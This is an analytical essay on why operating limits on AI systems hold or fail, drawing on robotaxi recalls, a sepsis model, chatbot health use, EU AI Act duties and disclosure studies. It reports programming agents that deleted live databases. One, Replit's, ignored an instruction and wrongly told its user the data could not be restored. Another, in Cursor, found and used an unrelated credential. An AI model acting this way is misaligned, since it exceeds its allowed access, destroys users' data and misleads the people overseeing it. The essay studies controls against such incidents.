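A robotaxi has no driver who can ignore the limits in the manual. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It owns its cars and can change the software in all of them within days. If software enforcement were enough to make operating limits hold, Waymo's limits should hold.

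Many declared limits hold once a system is in use. Waymo can reliably keep a robotaxi out of a district or off a type of road because the car tracks its own position. Waymo has had much more trouble with limits that depend on conditions the car has to detect as it drives, and closed freeway lanes are the clearest example.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
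| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California barred Waymo from its freeways; Waymo left freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

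Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the May events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is a conflict between two safety rules, which a better camera would not solve. The June software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone, but this was not enough. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, points out that the last three cars entered closed lanes only days after the November update.

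The California Department of Motor Vehicles then imposed a much simpler limit by banning Waymo's cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 11 November and will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The department cited cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working. A freeway ban is cruder than a ban on entering closed lanes, but a car can check it against a map. As of late November, keeping cars off freeways was also Waymo's only remedy for the latest recall, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

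Floods led to similar problems. On 20 April an empty Waymo detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but did not stop. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says it narrowed the approved operating conditions the same day, using weather controls and map changes. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

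These limits depend on predicting where water will collect. In May, heavy rain stranded another Waymo in Atlanta. On 18 November, Waymo tracked a storm approaching San Francisco, reduced its fleet and then paused the service at about 11 a.m. By then, one car was blocking a flooded intersection and another was out of action, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Pausing an hour earlier might have prevented both problems, but a company that pauses for every storm will lose many hours of service to harmless rain.

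Robotaxis also fail inside their declared limits. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025, but most of the known incidents happened after that. NHTSA has therefore opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, so Waymo can hardly exclude them from its operating conditions and has to make its cars behave properly around them.

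Waymo's failures have been much less harmful than Autopilot's. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statements that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries and that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But the raw counts are not comparable, since Autopilot was in about two million cars and Waymo has fewer than 5,000, and a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone may have been lucky.

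### A sepsis model that kept to its purpose

In the best-known medical case, however, hospitals used the system for exactly the purpose its developer intended. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, offered a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis so that staff could act sooner. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although few outsiders had checked its accuracy.

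*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 with which patients developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7 per cent.

Epic had reported that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time, but Wong and colleagues found 63 per cent, not far above chance. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis:

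843/6,971 ≈ 0.12.

Staff would have to assess about eight patients flagged by Epic's sepsis model to find one with sepsis. The model also missed 1,709 cases, or 67 per cent. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected far better warnings than it got.

Epic had developed the model with data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Patients and medical practice vary between hospitals and can change quickly within one. Covid-19 changed the operating environment in 2020, though the model's purpose stayed the same. Another study found that when the pandemic arrived, daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, so alerts per patient rose to about 2.2 times their previous level (1.43/0.65). The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

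In 2022 Epic revised its sepsis model. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can appear to predict sepsis when its output partly reflects the doctor's suspicion.

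A 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues in *NEJM AI* tested the older version for this problem, using more than 77,000 hospital stays. The model was meant to give early warning of sepsis. It ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted its scores from the whole stay, but 62 per cent of the time when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For scores from before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis, when a warning would have helped most, its accuracy was roughly at the level of chance.

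Training on local data should help, but a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work at another. A hospital can enforce a better limit by running the model silently at first and turning on the alerts only when local results pass a threshold. It can turn them off again if the number of alerts suddenly jumps.

### Chatbots as doctors and lawyers

Users of general chatbots, by contrast, often go beyond the stated purpose. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy has prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that these questions made up over 5 per cent of all messages.

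Many of these messages comply with the policy because they do not ask for tailored advice, such as a question about what a blood test measures. OpenAI's figures do not show how many people used an answer to decide whether to see a doctor or stop taking a drug, but 1 per cent of 40 million people a day would be 400,000.

OpenAI responded the same month by making health an explicit purpose. It introduced ChatGPT Health, which has extra privacy protections and can connect to medical records, but stated that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Acknowledging that people ask health questions is more realistic than ignoring it, and it lets the company design and test for that use. The line between explaining a result and diagnosing a patient still depends largely on how the model interprets each question.

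Users also see fewer reminders of the limit. Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave successive models the same kinds of medical questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26 per cent in 2022 to about 1 per cent in 2025. Developers may have dropped disclaimers because the models improved and people ignored the warnings. Still, very few patients will see a restriction that appears only in the terms of use.

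A randomised study in *Nature Medicine* by Bean and colleagues (2026) shows that a model's medical knowledge does not guarantee that its users will benefit from it. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details, and the models sometimes mixed good and bad suggestions.

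The study used models from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge and probably produce better questions. But its lesson about testing still applies, because a provider that tests only the model's answers to complete, well-written cases has not tested how millions of people use it.

In law, the evidence comes mostly from court records. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of cases in which someone submitted material invented by an AI system, such as non-existent judgments. By the end of 2025 it had more than 700 entries. Many involved people without a lawyer, but some involved lawyers, although their professional rules already require them to check what they file. The database includes only inventions that a court noticed, and it doesn't measure how many people got useful help.

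A provider can't easily enforce these written limits. Refusing all medical questions would be simple, but it would also turn away a parent asking at midnight whether a fever is dangerous. The provider can more usefully enforce narrower rules, such as requiring that every court judgment cited in a draft appear in a legal database.

### Agents with more access than they needed

An agent's misunderstanding can directly cause damage. In three well-documented incidents, a programming agent destroyed part of a live system when its task did not require it to.

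In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. His instruction had been the only safeguard against the deletion. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and it announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Giving the agent a credential that opened only a development copy would have prevented the loss.

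In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon let the company's Kiro agent fix a problem in a tool that customers use to track their costs. The agent deleted the tool's environment to rebuild it, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026. The service was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon blamed user error and misconfigured access, not AI, and added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A role with permission to repair the environment but not delete it would have prevented the deletion.

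Amazon's explanation is partly convincing, because a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. But this is a reason to start with permissions when setting controls, since Amazon could have corrected them without knowing why the agent rebuilt the service. A person would also probably have hesitated before deleting a service that customers were using.

In April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. After a problem with a credential, it searched for another and found one in an unrelated file. It used that credential to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, and the live database and its backups disappeared within seconds. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for almost any action.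 Railway later recovered the data and added a delay before such deletions take effect.

A credential limited to web domains would have prevented this, whatever the agent intended. PocketOS had a purpose in mind for the credential, but the credential's permissions were not limited to that purpose. Separate backups would have made the mistake much easier to repair, though they would not have stopped the agent.

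These incidents strongly support IMDA's preference for access controls over instructions. They also show that a company has to check what each credential actually allows. Even then, a capable agent may find a gap, as OpenAI's research model did.

### When enforcement works better

A written limit works only if people or models follow it. Software can enforce a limit only if it can detect when someone is about to cross it, and some limits of each type are much easier for software to check than others.

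| Limit | Software can check directly | Software has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Whether the car is on a freeway | Whether cones close the lane ahead |
| Purpose | Whether the user works on an approved hospital ward | Whether a question calls for a diagnosis |
| Connections | Whether a credential opens the live database | Whether a permitted change to the data is a mistake |

The cases give good reason to enforce the limits in the middle column rather than only write them down. Tesla could have used a map to keep the steering function off unsuitable roads, and ordinary permissions would have stopped all three agents. Enforcement is usually better for the limits in the last column too, but it can fail repeatedly. A developer can then replace the limit with a cruder one that software can check, as California did with freeways, or add a human check where there is time for one.

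None of this evidence comes from experiments. For example, nobody randomly assigned drivers to a version of Autopilot that worked only on highways. The comparison between Ford and Tesla is closer to a fair test, but their drivers, roads and technology differ. Choosing the right access limit beforehand from hundreds of permissions is also much harder than naming it after an accident.

Incident reports are also a biased sample. NHTSA found that Tesla received automatic data largely from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police set off airbags. Other incidents become known because somebody happened to film them. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as the supporting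 evidence.

Successful limits are reported even less often, because a blocked deletion or a driver who reads the manual and turns Autopilot off rarely makes the news. Raw accident counts can therefore make a limit look better or worse than it is. For example, if 100 accidents occurred among a million users under a written limit, and 10 occurred among 10,000 users under an enforced one, the enforced limit would have fewer accidents but ten times the accident rate. The reports are good evidence of how limits fail, but they don't give a reliable failure rate.

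Limits can also be too tight. San Antonio had no Waymo service for five months after the April flood. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers, some passengers who had to travel another way were in more danger. Similarly, a sepsis alert threshold low enough to catch every case would exhaust the nurses with alerts.

Requiring approval for every action can tire reviewers in the same way. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Enforced limits can reduce the number of requests. When Anthropic restricted the agent to certain files and network connections and let it work freely within those limits, permission requests in the company's own use fell by 84 per cent.

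## Who can know how a general-purpose model will be used and connected

Usually no single company knows enough to set such limits. The developer of a general-purpose model knows how it behaves in tests, while the hospital or bank that uses it knows what the model is for, who talks to it and which databases it can open.

Many controls need both kinds of knowledge. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model gets the date wrong in one of every 2,000 booking messages. A hospital that uses the model in its appointments chatbot receives 600 such messages a day, so it can expect

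600 × 7/2,000 ≈ 2.1

wrong dates a week. The developer doesn't know how many messages the hospital gets, and the hospital would need a very large test to measure such a rare error. Only the hospital knows which appointments are for hearing tests, where a wrong date is a nuisance, and which are for chemotherapy, where it is dangerous. With both facts, it can decide to have a nurse confirm every chemotherapy date.

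Developers learn something about how their models are used from the messages they process. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that nearly 80 per cent of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, as classified by software, involved practical guidance, information or writing. Such figures help a developer decide what to test, but the categories are broad ("writing" includes both birthday cards and dismissal letters), and the study left out business accounts.

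The disagreement is mostly about who must find the missing information. Some people would make the developer anticipate how customers will use the model, others would make each customer investigate the model, and others would require the two to cooperate.

### When a customer becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem by moving the legal role of provider from one company to another. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

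- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

For general-purpose systems, the most important way a company becomes a provider is by changing the system's purpose. Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company has changed the purpose without changing the model, so it has to manage the risks, test the tool and document it as any other provider would. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) points out that an organisation can take on these duties without doing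 any development.

Other cases are much less clear. An employer might give all its staff a general assistant, and the human resources department might use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, then rank the candidates by hand. University lecturers might have a general assistant write exam questions and sample answers, then mark the exams themselves. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. That concern is reasonable, but the assistant's comparison can largely determine how a person ranks the candidates, so a very high threshold would miss some influential uses.

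Article 25 fits agents poorly because it assumes that somebody changed the system's purpose. An agent with access to a company's email and personnel files might start evaluating employees as one step in a broader task, such as planning a reorganisation, without anyone deciding to change its purpose.

Once a customer becomes the provider, the original provider no longer has that role for the system in question, but it still has to cooperate. The 2026 amendment made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply:

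- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

A large exception frees the original provider from these duties if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. A company that builds a hiring tool anyway has all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents under this rule. That is a good reason not to build the tool, but if the company does, applicants will be ranked by a system whose provider knows unusually little about the underlying model.

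Under a separate paragraph, the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies parts for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The European Union added AI models to the list of covered parts in 2026. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open source. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation for companies that build on those models, with some exceptions.

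### General-purpose systems that rule nothing out

The rule on changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. Whether a general-purpose system counts as high-risk depends heavily on how its provider presents it, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the authorities consider the instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documentation together. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material promotes the use. For example, a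 provider could not rely on a clause forbidding hiring decisions if its website offered a template for shortlisting candidates.

DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads the paragraph as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may set a high bar for providers. The bar seems higher for marketing than for engineering, because the paragraph calls for clear, concrete and coherent descriptions of the limits but does not require providers to detect or block the excluded uses. Tesla's manual also described where drivers should use Autopilot, but many drivers used it elsewhere.

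A consistent exclusion is still useful as a warning to customers that they will be responsible if they use the system for hiring. But a provider can write one without learning anything about its customers, and doing so costs far less than testing the system for every use in Annex III. Most providers of general-purpose systems will probably exclude those uses.

The guidelines are not binding, and the final version may differ. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

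### Suppliers that cannot see each other

The rule on written agreements works best when two companies know they are dealing with each other. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, explains why they often do not. A cloud company may host a model that another company developed, so the customer has a contract only with the cloud company. An agent may combine several models and call a search engine while it runs. The search company may not know that a hiring tool is using its results, and it is unlikely to negotiate a contract with every company whose agent uses its search engine.

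One way to deal with this is for the provider of the high-risk system to make a separate agreement with every supplier. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which each company gets information from its own suppliers and passes it on. This requires far fewer contracts and uses relationships that already exist. However, information can get lost at each step. If each of three companies passed on 80 per cent of what the next one needed, only

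0.8³ ≈ 0.51,

or about half, would reach the end of the chain. Article 25 is also largely silent on what companies further up the chain owe one another.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or conduct showed that they had accepted such a use. These limits would protect a weather service from thousands of questionnaires about AI, but they could also excuse the developer of the model that produces nearly all of a system's behaviour. Schnurr more convincingly suggests that the provider should be able to request more information about a part the more it affects the system's risks. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series in which both of Schnurr's papers appeared, though Schnurr alone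 is responsible for the views in them.

Suppliers also have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Describing a model's weakness to every customer before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Schnurr proposes publishing general information, sharing sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and showing the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Under the last option, a hospital would know that somebody had checked the weakness, but might not know enough to add its own protection against it.

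Sometimes only the organisation that connects AI systems knows how they are linked. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the first system updates it to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system's alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed that system. Neither provider has done anything wrong, and neither may know that the hospital linked the two. The hospital could test both systems together after each update, but only if the first provider tells it when one happens.

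### A part designed before the car

Carmakers have a method for a very similar problem. A chip manufacturer may develop a brake controller years before it knows which cars will contain it. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The method has five steps:

1. The supplier assumes which safety requirements the part will have to meet, including the risk class, and what the rest of the car will do.
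2. It develops and tests the part against those assumptions.
3. It gives customers a list of the assumptions, usually in a safety manual.
4. The integrator, which builds the part into a particular car, checks whether each assumption is true there.
5. If one is false, the companies work out whether the difference affects safety. If it does, they change the car or the part.

For example, the supplier might assume that a separate circuit will restart a frozen chip within 10 milliseconds. If the carmaker's circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the car will travel an extra 1.1 m at 100 km/h before the brakes respond. The carmaker can then fit a faster circuit or show that the delay is harmless.

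The developer of a language model sold through an online interface could state its assumptions in the same way. These three examples for the hospital's chatbot are invented.

| The developer assumes that | Reason | How the hospital checks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users are adults | The developer tested the safeguards only on conversations with adults | It looks up patients' ages in its booking records | False: teenagers book appointments too, so the hospital sends them to staff or asks the developer for more tests |
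| Software outside the model checks every change to a record | The model sometimes calls the wrong tool | It tries forbidden changes from a test account | True for bookings but false for phone numbers, so the hospital adds a check |
| The customer tests each new version of the model before using it | An update can change the model's answers | It reads the contract and runs its own test questions | False: the developer replaces versions automatically, so the hospital negotiates a fixed version |

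The list gives each company a clear job, so the developer does not have to predict that a hospital will use its model, and the hospital does not have to guess what the developer tested. An assumption can also become a control, as it does here with the check on phone numbers.

The analogy is weaker in several respects. A brake controller has a specific function, so its supplier can define failure and estimate how often it will happen. The developer of a language model can test it on adults' conversations but cannot guarantee what it will tell every adult. Confirming all the assumptions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for a chip.

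The list of assumptions is also likely to be incomplete. A chip supplier knows that voltage and temperature matter, but a model developer might not think of patients who write half in English and half in Polish, or who paste in a letter that contains hidden instructions.

Somebody also has to check the assumptions. A carmaker has safety engineers and a detailed contract with its supplier, but a small firm can often get access to a model with little more than a payment card and build a product in an afternoon. If nobody at the firm reads the assumptions, they are just another written limit. A developer could require customers to confirm each assumption before giving them access, but people also click through confirmations without reading them.

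Unlike a chipmaker, the developer of an online model can check some assumptions while customers use the model. It can see which languages people write in and which tools the model calls. To find out whether users are children, it would probably have to analyse the conversations, which a hospital may well refuse to allow.

### One surveillance system, two customers

Developers can also learn about how a model will be used by looking at the customer. The OECD illustrates this with a hypothetical system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and the programs on their laptops. It flags behaviour such as fatigue, aggression and frequent negative comments about the company.

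In one scenario, the developer sells the system to a company that has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. The company uses the system's analysis to help decide whom to dismiss for apparently organising a union. The OECD concludes that the developer *contributed* to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely.

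In the other scenario, a university gets access to the same system for a productivity study but also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD finds that the developer did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the university's reported use was unlikely to cause harm and the university was not a foreseeably high-risk customer.

The software is the same in both scenarios, and both customers monitor people without proper consent. The developer's responsibility differs because it depends on what the developer could reasonably have known before the sale. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it is less useful for choosing controls. The university's employees needed protection as much as the warehouse workers did, and a safeguard in the product could have helped both groups. For instance, the system could show each worker a notice and record consent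 before collecting data, and omit the flag for negative comments.

The developer might also bear some responsibility for the university's conduct. Under the OECD's guidance, a company can be *directly linked* to harm that a customer causes with its product, even if the company did not contribute to that harm. It should then use its influence to get the customer to stop, for example by threatening to withdraw access. A company that contributes to harm should also stop contributing and help remedy the damage.

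Checking every customer this closely would be impractical for a general-purpose system with thousands of customers. The OECD recommends starting with the areas of greatest risk and flagging certain sales for further checks, perhaps as part of existing export control checks. A developer might flag customers in policing or recruitment but let a bakery sign up without further checks. This would catch the employer with the bad record but not the university, so the developer would still need safeguards in the product.

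### Dividing duties for agents

Agents usually involve more companies than a surveillance product does. IMDA's simplified supply chain includes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the system providers that build the agents, deployers and end users. One company can have several roles. For example, a bank that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer.

IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do, but it doesn't list fixed duties for each company in the chain. It advises deployers to divide the other duties by contract. The contract should cover matters such as security, performance guarantees and data protection. If it leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

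A deployer can find it hard to see what another company's agent infers from conversations, or how it stores and uses data. IMDA recommends asking the vendor to disclose the agent's capabilities and how it handles data. The deployer should also ask for controls that it can use itself:

- access keys that open only particular services
- a separate identity for each agent
- logs of the tools the agent called and the data it opened

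If the vendor does not offer these, the deployer can choose another product, build its own or give the agent a smaller job. The last option is useful because it doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. A small clinic has little power to make a large software company reveal how its scheduling agent works, but it can give the agent a list of open appointments without giving it access to patients' records.

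Responsibilities can also be overlooked within a company. PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case confirms that the system is suitable for its purpose, a risk team advises on access and other controls, and specialists check the drafts. The team that built the system watches for changes in the underlying models and manages the updates. Without this monitoring, a model change might go unnoticed until the specialists saw that the drafts had got worse.

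Some suppliers let customers adjust the controls to facts that only the customers know. CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent, can read files without approval but by default needs approval to edit them or run commands. A customer can relax these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project that holds passwords to live systems. Tencent can't easily know which kind of project a customer has, so a cautious default makes sense, since it protects customers who never open the settings.

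Suppliers can also pass on what they know about typical mistakes. X0PA, which sells AI recruitment agents, trains recruiters to recognise when its agents may misread an unusual career. Article 25 will require some providers to share this kind of information about failures. IMDA's account includes no figures on how often recruiters then correct such mistakes.

### What suppliers disclose

Dividing the duties helps only if the information reaches the people who need it. The public evidence suggests that much of it is missing.

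In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses and performance in tests. Liang and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. About 74 per cent of the cards described how the model was trained, but only about 17 per cent had a completed section on limitations and about 15 per cent had one on evaluation.

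Many of those models are small experiments that nobody will use in a hospital, so the low figures partly reflect hobbyists who saw no need to document them. A completed section can also fail to help an integrator choose a control, for example if it only asks people to "use the model responsibly".

Commercial AI products can be poorly documented. Fehr and colleagues (2024) assessed the public documents for 14 AI products for radiology that were certified for sale in Europe. The products received between 6.4 and 60.9 per cent of the possible points for transparency, with a median of 29.1 per cent. The law required their makers to declare a medical purpose, but the documents often did not describe the training data or the limits on where hospitals should use the products.

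Information about use is scarce as well. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major AI developers on what they make public, gave them an average of about 40 points out of 100, compared with 58 the year before. The researchers changed the criteria and the group of companies, so the drop does not show exactly how much transparency declined. Developers were particularly secretive about how people use their models and what effects the models have.

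The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., February 2026) examined 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about third-party tests. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with especially high autonomy. Nearly all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A deployer could therefore often read a detailed report on the model but learn little from it about what the agent does with its tools.

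All these studies examined public documents. A large bank may get much more information under a confidentiality agreement, and Article 25 mostly concerns such private exchanges. A small firm that signs up online probably gets little beyond the public documents. The studies also do not measure whether people who receive better information choose better controls.

### Where to put the duty

One argument for giving developers the main duty is that it takes less work overall. Suppose 5,000 companies build products on a model that follows instructions hidden in documents. If each spends 40 hours finding and studying this weakness, together they spend 200,000 hours, whereas the developer might need 2,000. Only the developer can retrain the model, and many of its customers have no safety staff. The developer also chose to sell the model for almost any purpose and profits from doing so, so it is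 not obvious that it should be excused for not knowing those purposes.

The argument for making deployers responsible starts with what they know and control, which developers cannot learn by testing the model. A hospital knows its patients, sets the agent's permissions and can decide not to use AI for a task. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, concludes that agents shift much of the relevant risk to deployment choices. In the three incidents in which programming agents destroyed live data, narrower access would have prevented the damage whatever the model did. If developers were responsible for every use, they might read all their customers' messages or refuse to serve hospitals, and neither would be good for patients.

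Supporters of a shared duty can point to the hospital's chemotherapy appointments, where the error rate comes from the developer and the danger depends on the patient. When companies share the duty, each may assume the other has dealt with a problem. A written list of assumptions reduces this risk because one company must state each assumption and the other must confirm it. A shared duty seems the best of the three options for customers with the staff to check the assumptions. For the small firm with a payment card, the developer probably has to provide safe defaults and block the most dangerous connections until the firm shows it can manage them.

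Better evidence could change this judgement. Researchers could record, for several hundred incidents, who knew the missing fact beforehand or could easily have found it, and who could have acted on it. The case for a stronger duty on developers would grow if most incidents came from weaknesses that many customers shared, and the case for one on deployers would grow if most came from local permissions and connections. If one company often had the information but never passed it on, the priority would be to enforce disclosure.

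A developer could also run an experiment in which it randomly assigns new business customers to receive either its ordinary documentation or a list of assumptions that they must confirm. Auditors would then check the customers' systems for serious mistakes in permissions or testing. If the list halved the rate of such mistakes from 10 to 5 per cent, the experiment would need about 430 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
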